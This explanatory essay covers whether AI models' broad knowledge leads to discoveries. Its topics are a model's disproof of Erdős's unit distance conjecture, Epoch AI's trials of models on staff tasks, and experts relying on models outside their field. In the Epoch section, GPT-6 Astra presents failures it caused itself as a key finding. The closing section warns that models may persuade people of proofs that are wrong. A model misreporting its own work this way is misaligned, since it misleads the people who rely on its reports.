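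Others have looked for the cause in how companies use or train models. In the essay *ai daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes that models should "daydream", or spend computing time looking for links between distant subjects. Gwern expects this to be expensive, so companies might use it mainly to produce training data for cheaper models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, saw a more fundamental problem. As Slashdot reported in March 2025, Wolf argued that models only fill gaps between known facts, while a breakthrough requires questioning those facts.

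*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) traces models' uneven abilities to mental skills that shape people's behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include monitoring one's own thinking and abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits the facts. If this is right, scientific papers would be poor training for these skills, because they record conclusions but seldom the ideas that scientists dropped along the way.

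Patel's comparison may also overestimate people. Millions of them must have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift. Knowing two facts isn't enough to connect them, because there are so many pairs to consider. A thousand topics make 499,500 pairs, and someone who could dismiss 99% of them at a glance would still have about 5,000 to check. In medicine, one check could require a clinical trial. Mathematicians can check an idea much more easily, so one would expect broad knowledge to produce results there first.

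### A geometry problem with a solution from number theory

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians present a shorter version of the proof and comment on it. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

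Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Each grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors of this form, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives four results, such as 4 + 7i, all at distance √65 from zero. Quarter turns of these four give 16 numbers. Every grid point away from the edges therefore has 16 others at distance √65 from it, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1.

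Using more primes gives each point more partners but also makes the distance longer, which requires a bigger grid. The number of pairs is about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the part of the exponent above 1 slowly shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this part must shrink to zero in every arrangement.

The model kept the primes fixed and made the number system bigger. In larger systems, one ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors. With f pairs there are 2^f ways to choose one factor from each, so the number of possible partners can grow exponentially. Other quantities grow with the size of the system and would normally cancel this gain. But number theorists already knew of infinite towers of number systems, based on work by Golod and Shafarevich, in which those quantities grow too slowly to cancel it. The last step is to project the points onto a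 plane so that partners stay exactly one unit apart.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an arrangement of size f has n = A^f points and that each has B^f partners, with B greater than 1. Then:

Pairs ≈ ½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + log B ÷ log A)

The extra part of the exponent, log B ÷ log A, does not depend on f, so it stays the same however many points there are. If A were 100 and B were 2, it would be 0.15. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, it is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive amount is enough to disprove the conjecture.

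Most of the ideas already existed. Other mathematicians had used the same kind of tower in coding theory and to study how tightly spheres can pack. The new step was to apply number systems of ever-increasing size to this problem in plane geometry. Patel had asked about this kind of connection.

### Breadth, patience and a willingness to doubt Erdős

Six of the nine mathematicians suggest fairly directly why the model succeeded or why people had not.

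| | Earlier contact with the problem | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Bloom | Had put it on a list of ten top Erdős problems | Great patience together with wide technical knowledge |
| Timothy Gowers | Had thought about it a little | Encyclopaedic knowledge and less need to ration time |
| Daniel Litt | Knew the statement but little of its history | People may have fixed on a wrong belief, or lacked ideas from another area |
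| Arul Shankar | None | Some mix of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a leaning towards constructions |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly looked for a counterexample | Ability to keep going in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | Nobody had a reason to bring the right experts together to look for a counterexample |

Breadth is only part of most of these explanations. Bloom writes that to find the construction, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number systems, and know enough about the towers to see that existing theory would finish the job. Only the last of these clearly requires knowing a second field.

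Tsimerman's experience is the best evidence that knowing both fields was not enough. He had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had also considered letting the size increase, but such constructions are hard to think through and often fail. Will Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because the most natural extension of Erdős's grid, which uses one larger number system at a time, gives the same bound whichever system one picks. That result gives no reason to expect that a sequence of systems would do better.

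Gowers offers a way to think about how much patience can achieve. Imagine giving experts the shortest set of hints that would let them rebuild a proof. A rough measure of the proof's difficulty is then:

Difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, and t is the time the experts need once they have the hints. The 2^k reflects that experts without hints could still try every combination. Ten bits give about a thousand combinations, and 40 give about a trillion. Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample, which is close to a single bit, though a surprising one. Gowers suspects that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and that an earlier human breakthrough, Guth and Katz's work on a related distance problem, would have needed a much longer set.

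On this account, a model's broad knowledge makes it one of the "experts" who could use the hints, and its patience lets it do without them if not too many are needed. Gowers admits he is speculating wildly, and he does not expect progress to stop at problems of this kind. But the account fits what Shankar saw in the model's written reasoning. The model tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, quickly dropped most of them, and spent a large majority of its effort trying to find a counterexample.

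Wood believes the right experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together for as long as they later spent on the model's proof. But telling them to look for a counterexample would already have given them Gowers's first hint, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Wood argues more convincingly that geometers had worked on the problem for decades, while Wood and Shankar, who know the number theory, had never heard of it. Specialists can combine what they know only if someone has a reason to bring them together. Litt concludes from this that incentives to specialise may have kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

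The model's command of the second field was also incomplete. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published a way to find infinitely many suitable primes, but the model's proof used a weaker version of their argument and several primes at once. The model had made the connection first, but a specialist, Sawin, then saw that a single prime was enough.

One success is also weak evidence of how often broad knowledge helps. Litt points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve. OpenAI's much larger run later in 2026 fully solved only about 6% of the problems. Sawin looked at whether the new idea would work on two related distance problems and found serious obstacles in both. But everyday use of AI in mathematics is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged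 using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

The disproof therefore partly answers Patel's question by showing that a model can combine ideas from distant fields to get a result that specialists had missed for 80 years. But the person Patel imagined would have noticed the connection without being asked, whereas the model found it after OpenAI gave it the problem, which fits Cowen's joke about not having asked.

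### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the output by the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

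Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

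The most revealing mistake came from GPT-6 Astra, which ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra surely had the facts it needed to avoid this, since any introduction to language models explains that they stop when they reach their output limit, but it failed to consider its own set-up as the cause. This was a lapse in domain-general skill, like the undergraduates' poor choices of values in the memory experiment.

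Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, and the model produced a cluttered chart with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required picking up a pattern from examples or using judgement.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests asking a model to review its own draft would not have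 fixed the problem.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in that round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The test had few tasks, so some of the gap may be luck. But one would also expect such a gap if specialist work depends on abilities that ordinary benchmarks mostly miss.

The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest. The work was also judged by the standard of a single organisation, which its staff have had a long time to learn. Capable researchers from elsewhere might fail some of the tasks too, and testing them would show how much of the models'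 shortfall comes from not knowing how Epoch works.

### Work that is hard to check

The mathematics result and the Epoch results are easier to reconcile if the important difference between tasks is how easily someone can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to confirm, and on open-ended ones. They expect models to keep improving quickly. But when they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

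The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models released over three years were given the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The ability would have seemed to appear suddenly if only success or failure had been recorded, but finer measurements showed steady progress years earlier. The first models' attempts were so far off that a checking program would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to verify. Some tasks that look open-ended today may likewise look verifiable once models get closer to doing them properly.

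This reply weakens the inference from rejected papers, since a rejection doesn't show whether a paper was nearly good enough or hopeless, but it doesn't refute the claim that the gap is growing. If models went from 50% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 45% on open-ended ones, their open-ended score would have more than doubled, yet the gap would have grown from 30 points to 45. The post also rests on a single task with a known result to aim for, and a grader has much less to go on when the task is deciding which research is worth doing.

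Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that ordinary benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what models can do in practice, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely. In the project's first experiment, an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made only two errors, and a person had to step in for one of them. The task was long and messy, though Apple's approval was a fairly clear test of success.

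Some experienced users already see good judgement in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for the launch. In one attempt, it produced a video that Mollick considered creative and clever. Mollick still found important areas where the model was well behind people, but says that these gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. This is one writer's impression of a showpiece, and the model could choose what to make, which it could not do in Epoch's tasks.

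An answer can be easy to check and still take judgement to find. Deciding to look for a counterexample to a conjecture that nearly everyone believed took judgement, which by Shankar's account was excellent. But the model could make many poor judgements along the way and still succeed, because calculations usually show when a construction doesn't work. There is no similar check for a research article with the wrong emphasis, so somebody has to notice the problem, and the models in Epoch's test tended to judge their own version best. Broad knowledge should therefore help most where a model can try many combinations and reliably discard the bad ones. Patel's example of a medical cure is a harder case, since testing even a good guess might take years of trials.

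### Experts who use a model outside their specialty

A model's breadth could also help specialists directly, by filling gaps in their knowledge of a neighbouring field while they supply the judgement. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall. Each radiologist had few cases from their own subspecialty, so most of this gain must come from cases outside it. The gain on cases within it was about the same, so the explanations apparently helped about as much outside a radiologist's subspecialty as within it.

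This is good news for a radiologist with an unfamiliar scan, but GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the doctors could have gained simply by accepting its answers. The result therefore doesn't show that doctor and model together achieved something neither could alone. On a case that required more than textbook knowledge, the radiologist would have more to gain from good advice but would be less likely to recognise bad advice.

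In Anthropic's more open-ended crop disease exercise, generalists with a model did nearly as well as specialists with one. But no teams worked without a model, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the generalists' performance came from the model rather than their own training in microbiology.

Similarly, several of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof were dealing with a problem from outside their field. How well they could assess the model's proof depended on which part of the mathematics they knew. Litt had little experience of the geometry problem but was familiar with the towers of number systems, and soon became convinced that the proof was correct. Gowers had at least thought about the problem, but he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail and relied partly on colleagues who had it. Wood warns that in many cases it will be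 easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Experts who use a model outside their own field are the most exposed to that risk.
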